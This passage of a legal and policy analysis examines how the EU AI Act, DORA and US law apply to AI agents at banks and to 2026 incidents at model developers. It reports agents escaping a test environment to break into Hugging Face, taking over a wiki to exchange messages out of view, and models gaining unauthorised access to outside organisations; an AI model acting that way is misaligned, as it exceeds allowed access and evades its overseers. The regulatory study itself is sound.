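The Act does not require a person to approve every decision. According to *Deployer obligations*, a guide from RTR, Austria's telecommunications and broadcasting regulator, the provider builds the means of human oversight into the system, and the deployer assigns people with the competence, training and authority to use them. At the bank, one company would have to do both.

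Before launch, the bank must also assess whether the agent meets the requirements, a step the Act calls a conformity assessment. For credit scoring, the provider does this itself, without an outside body. It then signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. As a deployer, the bank must assess how the agent could affect customers' fundamental rights before first using it, and tell customers that it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them. A customer whose limit the agent cut could ask the bank to explain the agent's role in the decision.

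A bank that already follows DORA would recognise much of this, but the main addition is the attention to fundamental rights. A bank testing for resilience might be satisfied if the agent's new limits caused no more defaults than the old ones. The Act would also require it to consider whether the agent treated women, older people or ethnic minorities worse than other customers with similar finances.

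### When an update is a substantial modification

After launch, the provider needs a new conformity assessment if it makes a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Adding credit limits to the refund agent would alter its purpose, but the developer's update at 02:00 is harder to classify.

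If the bank's assessment had covered future model updates and set the tests each must pass, an update that passed would not be a substantial modification. If the assessment had not covered updates and the new model pushed the agent's accuracy below the declared level, the update would be a substantial modification, and the bank would have needed a new assessment before continuing to use the agent. The bank could not have known this until it tested the agent on Tuesday, 30 hours too late. In practice, a bank can rely on this rule only if it controls when updates arrive.

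The developer might even become responsible for the agent, because Article 25 makes any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system its provider. The bank could argue that the developer did this by replacing the model. The developer would answer that it had changed its own product, and that the bank had chosen to connect that product to the agent. Nobody can settle the question until the high-risk rules apply.

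### Reporting a serious incident

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale. A serious incident is a malfunction that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the reporting deadlines, which run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

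| Event | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The provider must report sooner if it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first. If a deployer other than the provider discovers the problem, it must tell the provider immediately. The Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

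In a 2028 version of the refund failure, the update also makes the agent cut 3,000 customers' credit limits, and women lose credit twice as often as men in the same financial position. The cuts would probably breach EU law on equal treatment, which would make them a serious incident. The bank would have 15 days from Tuesday morning to report them, or two days if the infringement was widespread. The loss of 800 customers' documents might also be a serious incident, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right.

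These deadlines are long compared with DORA's, under which the supervisor would hear of the failure on Tuesday evening. But the Act also requires the authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. While investigating, the bank must inform the authorities before it changes the agent in a way that could hide the cause. It should therefore save its logs and settings before returning to an earlier model. It may be unable to save the faulty model itself, since only the developer has a copy.

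As with refused refunds, the bank first has to notice the problem. A woman whose limit falls cannot see what happened to similar men, so the 15-day period may never begin unless the bank compares the two groups.

### Fines

Under Article 99, a company that breaches the main duties of a provider or deployer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. The maximum for giving authorities false or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For smaller companies, the lower of the two figures applies.

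The article's list of duties that carry the €15 million maximum does not include incident reporting under Article 73, so national law sets the penalty for a bank that reports late. An authority setting a fine must consider whether another authority has already fined the company for the same conduct, which should limit double punishment under the Act and financial law. Customers do not receive any of the money from these fines.

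### Where the Act relies on financial law

Lawmakers knew that banks already had extensive duties of this kind, and they let financial firms meet some of the Act's requirements through them.

| Article | What changes for a bank | What stays under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Following financial rules on internal governance meets most of the duty to have a quality management system | Risk management, monitoring after launch and procedures for reporting serious incidents |
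| 26 | Following the same rules meets the deployer's duty to monitor the system | Competent human oversight, use according to instructions and notice to customers |
| 73 | A provider that already reports under an equivalent EU law reports only infringements of fundamental rights | Reports of those infringements |
| 74 | The national financial supervisor normally acts as market surveillance authority | The supervisor's task of checking compliance with the Act |

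Banks may also build the Act's requirements for monitoring after launch into their existing systems, according to *Chapter IX*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant articles.

Taylor Wessing reports that the Commission's draft guidance treats DORA as an equivalent reporting law. For the 2028 failure, the bank would report the wrong payments under DORA and the discriminatory credit limits under the AI Act. The two reports might go to the same authority, though in different forms and on different days. Splitting the reports this way avoids duplication, but someone at the bank would have to recognise quickly that one update had caused two legally separate events.

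In November 2025 the European Banking Authority, one of the ESAs, published a comparison of the Act with EU banking and payments law, using credit scoring as the main example. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, but expected that combining the two sets of rules would take banks some effort.

In its *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026), the ECB welcomed the rule that banks can meet some duties through financial law. But it warned that bank supervisors generally "will not or cannot" pursue breaches of the AI Act, because their mandate is to keep banks safe and sound. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, national authorities must pass the ECB relevant findings from their market surveillance, but no equivalent rule lets the ECB pass its own findings back. If an ECB inspector noticed that a large bank's agent had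 no working human oversight, the authority that could act on it under the AI Act might not find out.

The ECB also expected conflicts over credit models. The internal models banks use to calculate how much capital they need are not high-risk under the Act. But under banking law they are supposed to play an essential role in approving loans, so they are closely tied to the credit-scoring models that are high-risk. Two authorities might therefore examine linked models at different times and give a bank conflicting guidance, even if the European Banking Authority is right that the Act and banking law do not contradict each other.

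The ECB asked lawmakers for an explicit right to share information. It also asked them to exclude simple, transparent statistical methods, such as logistic regression, from the high-risk rules for credit scoring. The Omnibus adopted that summer made neither change.

### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to simplify the Act, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission proposed the package in November 2025. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents national governments, did so on 29 June. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

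The amending regulation gives mostly practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing systems. Lawmakers concluded that starting on time would raise costs without good reason. Eurofi's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) reports an official's view that the wider package was a necessary response to overlapping laws, including the AI Act, DORA and data protection law. The law firm Loyens & Loeff notes that the delay leaves the Act's risk-based framework unchanged.

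In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported simplification but objected to postponing central protections while AI was spreading quickly. They asked lawmakers to keep the delay as short as possible. The delay for Annex III is 16 months, and during that time the high-risk rules do not protect a customer whose credit limit an agent wrongly cuts. Article 73 is formally in force already, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet, so banks have nothing to report under it.

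Under Article 111, the high-risk rules will not cover a system already in use before its new compliance date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launched an agent in 2027 to set credit limits could stay outside the rules for years. Most agents will change often, so many will come under the rules eventually. But neither the article nor the explanatory notes settle whether a new version of the underlying model counts as a significant design change, and the bank would have a reason to describe every update as minor.

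Delay also had an advantage. Without standards, a bank would have had to decide for itself how accurate an agent should be or how much oversight was enough, and 27 sets of national authorities might have disagreed with its answers. The case for exempting existing systems is weaker, because late standards do not justify exempting an agent once the standards are ready.

### Who supervises agents built by model developers

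The Omnibus also changed who supervises an agent when one company makes both the agent and the model inside it. A leaked Council paper, *Revised mandate for negotiations omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that governments and Parliament were still negotiating this in April. Under the final text, the European Commission's AI Office alone supervises such agents, including those where the two makers belong to the same corporate group. The exceptions include systems that financial institutions provide in connection with their financial services.

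The refund bank rents its model and builds its own agent, so its national financial supervisor would remain in charge. If the bank instead bought a finished credit-limit agent from the model's developer, the AI Office would supervise the developer and the national authority would supervise the bank. The developer would report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must promptly forward the information to a national authority in the country where the developer or its representative is based. That may not be the bank's country.

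A national authority that suspected the developer of a breach would have to ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office could take up to four months to say whether it would. That is slow for a failure that spreads in hours. Once it acts, though, the AI Office can inspect premises in the EU, demand access to the system, and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, compared with DORA's maximum of 1% for critical suppliers. It must also publish its decisions, so outsiders would learn more about a case than they usually do from banking supervision. The next section covers developers' further duties for the models themselves.

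### Agents whose behaviour drifts

In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues published the most detailed study of how the Act applies to agents. They analysed the Act, other EU laws and draft technical standards as they stood in January, and sorted agents into nine categories by function. They concluded that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

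Drift here means that an agent's behaviour changes while it is in use, for example after a model update. The Act accepts changes that the provider planned for, so the provider must be able to tell them from substantial modifications. A provider that cannot detect or trace a change cannot show that its first assessment is still valid or that the agent is still as accurate as declared. On this reasoning, the refund bank could not lawfully have set credit limits with a model that changed without notice, even if no customer had yet lost anything.

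The conclusion depends heavily on the word "untraceable". A bank can trace most drift if it uses a fixed model version, records every decision and repeats its tests after each change. It could also clear the agent's memory after each case, which would make the agent less useful but easier to assess. The finding is therefore a stronger argument against careless design than against the Act. It rules out some ways of building agents, which may be what lawmakers intended for systems that decide who gets credit.

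Nannini and colleagues find other difficulties specific to agents. An agent should have as few permissions as possible, and ordinary software outside the language model should enforce those limits, because an attacker can persuade a model to ignore its instructions. Human oversight may fail if training by trial and error has taught an agent to avoid interruptions. When an agent deals with other companies, the people it affects may not know that AI is involved. Nannini and colleagues advise starting with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. At the refund bank, this inventory would have included the agent's power to delete customers' documents, and someone might have questioned whether it needed that power.

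Nannini and colleagues did not test any agents, and some of their evidence will date quickly. In January 2026, only the draft standard on quality management had completed public consultation, and most of the others were confidential working drafts. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026. Nannini and colleagues also found no AI Office guidance specifically on agents when they wrote the study.

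### Whether the Act's institutions can handle agents

In a March 2026 analysis, Gardhouse and colleagues ask whether compliance with the Act would solve five of the problems agents cause: unreliable performance, misuse, privacy, fairness and oversight.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the performance qualities the Act relies on, which are accuracy, consistency and robustness, suit agents poorly. Accuracy measured per step can be misleading for longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time. Its provider could truthfully declare 99% accuracy while customers saw mistakes in about 18% of such tasks. Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness comes closest to what matters but is hard to achieve in practice.

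They also find that the Act barely addresses deliberate misuse, though the voluntary code of practice for model developers requires much more. Its privacy rules are hard to apply to an agent that moves between someone's work and private life, because information appropriate in one setting may not be in the other. They consider the Act lacking on fairness, both in the decisions agents make and in who benefits from them. Its oversight rules assume more human involvement than companies want when they use agents.

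Criticisms of the Act's institutions are at least as serious. Companies help write the standards and then largely judge their own compliance, which could weaken the limits on agents. The bank, for example, would assess its credit-limit agent without an outside body. Splitting responsibility between national authorities and the AI Office could delay action. Authorities also need expensive technical expertise that governments struggle to provide. Even a well-staffed authority checks only from time to time on agents that act continuously.

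Much of this is prediction, because no authority has yet enforced the high-risk rules. The Omnibus has partly clarified who is responsible for what, but a bank and its supplier can still answer to different authorities. The criticism of intermittent checks applies less to banks than to most companies, because financial supervisors already question banks regularly. But if those supervisors look mainly at a bank's safety, as the ECB warned, more frequent contact may not uncover discrimination.

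### Rights and sectors outside financial law

The best argument for the Act is that it covers harms and companies that financial rules do not. DORA's thresholds do not measure whether an agent treats groups differently. The bank in the 2028 example might save money by cutting women's credit limits. Equality law already forbids that, but a customer has to suspect discrimination before she can complain. Under the Act, the bank must check for discrimination before launch and keep records that could prove it later.

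The Act makes a greater difference outside finance. Suppose an employer's recruitment agent starts rejecting applicants over 50 after a model update. The employer does not have to file a DORA report and has no financial supervisor, and the applicants cannot claim lost earnings under the Product Liability Directive. From December 2027, the agent's provider will have to test for bias and report such an incident, and the employer will have to assign a competent person to oversee the agent. The high-risk list also includes public services, as the European Commission's *Essential Services* explains. A welfare office that uses an agent to decide who receives essential benefits will have to treat the agent as high-risk.

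The records could also help people who suspect discrimination but cannot see how the system works, a problem Derek Mobley faced in his case against Workday. Under Article 77, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents that companies must keep under the Act. Since the Omnibus, they request these through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. People who want compensation still have to sue under other law.

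## Incidents at the companies that develop the models

Financial rules on AI agents apply first to the regulated firms that use them. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent did damage before any such firm had used it. OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software when an agent left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Financial supervisors had no regulated firm to question, and OpenAI is not one of the suppliers that EU or UK authorities oversee directly.

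### The incidents of 2026

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July, having reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agent was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the agent ran on its models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state alleges hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

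OpenAI says the agent was trying to pass its test and concluded that Hugging Face probably held the answers. *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, a statement from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a group of small technology companies, warns that almost everything known about the incident comes from the company at fault.

The breach prompted Anthropic to look into its own models. It found three unrelated examples of the same behaviour, according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). One of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

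Two older OpenAI incidents became public in September. In one, agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and exchanged messages there in about 18,000 posts. The other involved RubyGems, a public store of software that programmers reuse. After suspicious activity in May, RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files (The Brussels Times, *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*, 2026). Outside researchers linked the activity to OpenAI's agents four months later (Kovacs, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to gather public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

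| OpenAI incident | When it happened | Who traced it to OpenAI | OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement | Report to the EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Spring 2026 | Outside researchers | 5 September | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems | May 2026 | Outside researchers | By 12 September | None by 18 September |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | OpenAI, after Hugging Face detected the attack | 21 July | Yes |

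Anyone writing a rule that relies on developers to report their own failures has to take this record into account. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that he did not know why a leading developer would not constantly monitor its agents' logs.

### What the AI Act requires of model developers

Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed separate duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 53, a developer must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. It must also give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do.

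The refund bank is one of those companies. If the model's developer had signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, it would normally have to answer the bank's request for further information within 14 days. The bank could then have an answer before its final DORA report was due. But the duty is to help companies understand and integrate the model, and it does not clearly extend to explaining why an update made the agent refuse valid claims. Article 53 also does not expressly require the developer to announce updates in advance.

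Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which are the most capable ones, whose failures could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use
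- track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office with possible corrective measures
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against cyberattack.

The Act requires the report "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days, whereas the Code of Practice does. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta must still comply with Article 55, but the Code's deadlines don't apply to it.

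| Event | First report due after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

Apart from the cybersecurity deadline, these match the deadlines for high-risk systems under Article 73. The developer must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

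OpenAI knew by 21 July that its models were involved in the Hugging Face breach, so the Code's five-day reporting deadline passed by 26 July. If an agent had done the same damage from inside a European bank, the bank would probably have had to notify its supervisor within 24 hours of noticing it.

The developer in the refund case would probably have nothing to report under Article 55. The €1.9 million is a financial loss, which is not obviously "harm to property". The destruction of 800 customers' documents might breach data protection law, but the developer cannot see what the bank's agent deleted, so it would find out only if the bank told it.

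### Which incidents OpenAI reported

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) confirm. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv in September that the AI Office knew of the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not sent a formal report.

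Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" fairly narrowly. The incident may have fallen below the reporting threshold if the agents only looked up public information, as OpenAI maintains, but the case for a report is much stronger if they caused the four-day suspension and the clean-up. OpenAI has to decide whether to report, and it also has the best evidence of what its agents did. It disputes the outside researchers' account.

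News reports disagree on whether OpenAI filed an EU incident report about the hijacked German wiki. In early September, The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cited Reuters as reporting that the Commission had confirmed the filing. Later that month, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The confusion may come from a remark by Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier. In The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), he mentions receiving an incident report from OpenAI, but the article does not specify which incident it covered, and he may have meant the Hugging Face report.

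It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and there was no apparent serious property damage. Under the Code, developers should consider "near misses" when they reassess their safety measures, a lower threshold than for reporting. So a developer could learn from an incident like the wiki without telling the AI Office.

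### The Commission's powers since August

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's admission. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Omnibus that postponed the high-risk rules did not change this date. Article 88 gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so the refund bank's financial supervisor could not enforce them itself but could ask the Commission to act against the developer. Under Article 89 the bank could also complain to the AI Office, which now has a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models.

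*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers that become more intrusive by stages. The Commission can first demand documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are inadequate, or if its Scientific Panel of independent experts raises a formal alert, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 and require access to it, including to its source code. Under Article 93 it can order a developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk or, in an extreme case, to withdraw the model. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Article 94 protects a developer's right to be heard before the Commission decides.

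Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, about six times the maximum total of DORA's daily penalties for a designated supplier with the same turnover. The same maximum fine under Article 101 applies to a developer that gives the Commission incomplete or misleading information.

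The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU and had found the Office very cooperative before August. The requests showed that the Office now expected developers to have their documents ready.

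On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Five days earlier she had told the Scientific Panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In Dublin she named no companies, but Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). These were probably among the requests of 24 August.

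A request for information is not a finding of breach. The Commission has not publicly accused either company of breaking the Act and has fined neither.

### Whether the Act covers a model still under test

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the two cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape before release. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Scannell thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service if the agent escaped during development. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the German think tank cep,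 also treats an internal test of an unreleased model as outside the Act.

An unnamed Commission official took the opposite view, telling Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing. But the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

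The wording supports arguments on both sides. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's systems were real. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition. The Commission has a stronger argument under Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its release. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen during training. This suggests that lawmakers wanted the AI Office to know about such models early.

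Scannell's side can reply that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. This is probably the better reading for a model that nobody has put on the market. The Commission's interpretation makes more practical sense, because the people whose systems an agent enters do not care whether its developer had started selling the model, but a court may still follow the definition.

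The Hugging Face case avoids part of the problem because one of the two models in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. The SME Alliance argues that OpenAI therefore had a duty to secure it and report serious incidents. OpenAI could answer that the other model, which it never released, was mainly responsible.

Herbosch and Hannes Bastians argue in the legal publication Lawfare that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. If OpenAI had run the same test with only the unreleased model, then on Scannell's reading the AI Office could not have demanded a report. A released model could also cause an incident that nobody had to report. If it entered a company's systems, read some files and left without damaging anything, the developer might conclude in good faith that this was not a serious incident. The Code's provision on cybersecurity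 breaches is broader, but it binds only companies that chose to sign.

MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers have begun to ask whether the EU should update the Act to cover the risks of models still under test. One modest change would require a report whenever a model, released or not, gets out of its test environment and reaches somebody else's systems.

### Computer misuse and cybersecurity law

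Criminal law on hacking applies to everyone and makes no exception for research. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would probably prohibit what the agent did if a person had done it. But no person directed the agent. The main offences in the United States and the United Kingdom require intent, and OpenAI meant to run a test. The UK's Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, and Mishcon de Reya asks whether releasing a harmful system negligently or recklessly should be an offence.

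Intent was easier to establish in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, because Perplexity meant its browser agent to log in to customers' Amazon accounts. When an agent breaks into a system while pursuing a test score, prosecutors have an act that looks criminal but nobody who intended it. They might have a stronger case after a later incident, since a developer that has already lost control of its agents would find it harder to say it had no idea what they might do. Hugging Face's complaint to law enforcement has not led to any publicly known charge, and Delangue said in July that he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent".

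Cybersecurity law produces quick reports, but mostly from the victim. Under the EU's general cybersecurity law, a company in a listed sector must warn its national authority within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. If the law applied to Hugging Face, the company would have had to file that warning before it knew that an AI developer was responsible. The law would not require the developer to report a break-in at another company. The authority could therefore have a prompt and accurate report of the damage that did not mention OpenAI.

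### The lawsuits in California

Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for $100 million without going to court. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* describes Delangue's public request.

The lawsuit that followed in September came from a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST sued OpenAI in a California state court under the state's computer crime law, arguing that the company is responsible for what its agents do. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the suit also alleges OpenAI knew its agents were running out of control without proper safeguards. That allegation could help show intent. LASST is asking the court to prevent OpenAI's agents from hacking again, according to *OpenAI lawsuit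 asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

LASST may first have to persuade the court that it is entitled to sue. California's computer crime law lets the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data bring a civil suit if they suffered a loss, and LASST does not own Hugging Face's servers.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing. Neither claim depends on a rule about AI. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, a figure that no incident report had revealed. OpenAI has also warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some of those agents reached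 employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

Bonta had demanded documents from OpenAI in September and, according to the complaint, received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted files. OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major developer faces. Anthropic's three cases partly support that objection, but it is as much a reason to sue more companies as to spare OpenAI.

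California is asking for an injunction, fines of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of profits. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the fines would total about $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. Counting each person whom OpenAI allegedly misled would give a far larger total. An injunction could matter more than the fines in either case, because a judge could set conditions for future tests. California's case does not raise the EU's dispute over Article 2(8), because a nuisance claim does not depend on whether anyone has released a product.

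The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is also investigating. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that on 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents. None of these US cases has yet produced a judgment or a payment.

### California's incident reports under SB 53

California also has a law written for AI developers, SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. The attorney general enforces penalties of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report (Regulatory Oversight, *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and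 Compliance Requirements*, 2025).

SB 53 covers more of the development stage than the AI Act in one respect, because it requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. But its definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face breach met none of these conditions.

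This may explain why Bonta's main claims rest on nuisance and unfair competition, even though his office enforces SB 53. The state keeps individual incident reports confidential, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI filed one. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, with the reports combined and the companies' names removed.

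## How fast each route has led to reports, sanctions and payment

By early December 2026, OpenAI's incidents had led to an EU incident report, official demands for documents and several lawsuits, but no fine or court-ordered payment. Supporters of relying on existing rules often argue that this route works faster than that. Nikhil Rathi of the FCA made a version of this argument, saying that legislation would never keep up with AI.

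One route can be faster than another because its law is in force sooner. After a failure, it can also lead sooner to a report to an authority, a formal question from that authority, a sanction, or payment to the people harmed. In the refund case, the supervisor would receive a report under DORA 40 hours after the update, but DORA would not get customers the €0.4 million the bank owes them.

The table compares the routes on each measure, with months rounded. The reporting times are legal deadlines, applied to the refund case where possible. The times for sanctions and payments come from real cases, and none of those sanctions was for a failure by an AI agent.

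| Route | Adoption to duties in force | Failure to first required report | Failure to first formal question | Failure to sanction | Failure to money for the injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | December 2022 to January 2025: 25 months | 40 hours in the refund case | No fixed time, possibly the same day | Under 18 months, for late reports | None under DORA |
| UK customer protection | July 2022 to July 2023: 12 months for the Consumer Duty | "Immediately", with no timetable | No fixed time | TSB: 4 years 8 months | TSB: before the fines |
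| US market access rule | Already in force | None under this rule | No fixed time | Knight Capital: 14 months | Knight bore the loss itself |
| Negligence law | Already in force | None | None | None | Moffatt: 15 months |
| Product Liability Directive | October 2024 to December 2026: 26 months | None | None | None | No claims yet |
| AI Act, model developers | June 2024 to August 2025: 14 months, with fines possible after 26 | 5 days under the Code for a serious cybersecurity breach, once the developer knows | 34 days after OpenAI's admission | No fine on OpenAI so far | None under the Act |
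| AI Act, high-risk systems | June 2024 to December 2027: 42 months | 2 to 15 days, once the provider knows | Authority must act within 7 days of the report | Not yet possible | None under the Act |

### From adoption to duties in force

EU lawmakers often allow about two years between adopting a law and applying it. For example, Parliament and the Council signed DORA on 14 December 2022, it entered into force a month later, and firms had until 17 January 2025 to prepare, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022). The Product Liability Directive and the Commission's power to fine model developers took about as long to apply. The AI Act's rules for credit scoring and recruitment were on the same schedule until the Omnibus delayed them by 16 months.

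AI-specific law can come into force much more quickly. California's SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it at the end of September 2025. It covers few companies and mostly requires them to publish safety plans and report incidents, which takes less preparation than testing a credit-scoring system against unfinished technical standards.

Firms do not always comply with a duty by the date it takes effect. Yiannis Tsoutsoukis, a regulatory strategist in Cyprus, cites research by the consultancy Deloitte in which only half of financial institutions expected to comply fully with DORA by the end of 2025, almost a year after it began to apply.

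### The first report and the first question

Financial rules such as DORA produce the earliest reports. Data protection law is slower but covers every industry. A company that accidentally destroys people's personal data must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The refund bank would have until 08:00 on Friday to report the 800 customers' lost documents. An online shop with the same agent would also have 72 hours.

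Reporting practice under DORA differs between countries and sectors, according to the *Report on major ICT-related incidents in the EU financial sector 2025* (2026), a summary of the first DORA figures by the Spanish securities regulator, CNMV. The regulator considers such differences typical of an early stage.

Supervisors can also respond before anyone has established a breach. On 23 July 2025 a cyberattack on Post, Luxembourg's state-owned telecoms company, cut off several thousand customers for almost eight hours. The next day the country's financial regulator published a sharply worded reminder of firms' duty to report technology incidents, according to Lëtzebuerger Journal's *Angesichts von Dora sucht der Finanzsektor nach Routine*.

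Not every supervisor moves at that pace. In late May, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reported that the ECB was pressing banks about AI-driven cyber risk, while US regulators had set no formal expectations. Both had long-standing powers over banks, so the law does not explain the difference.

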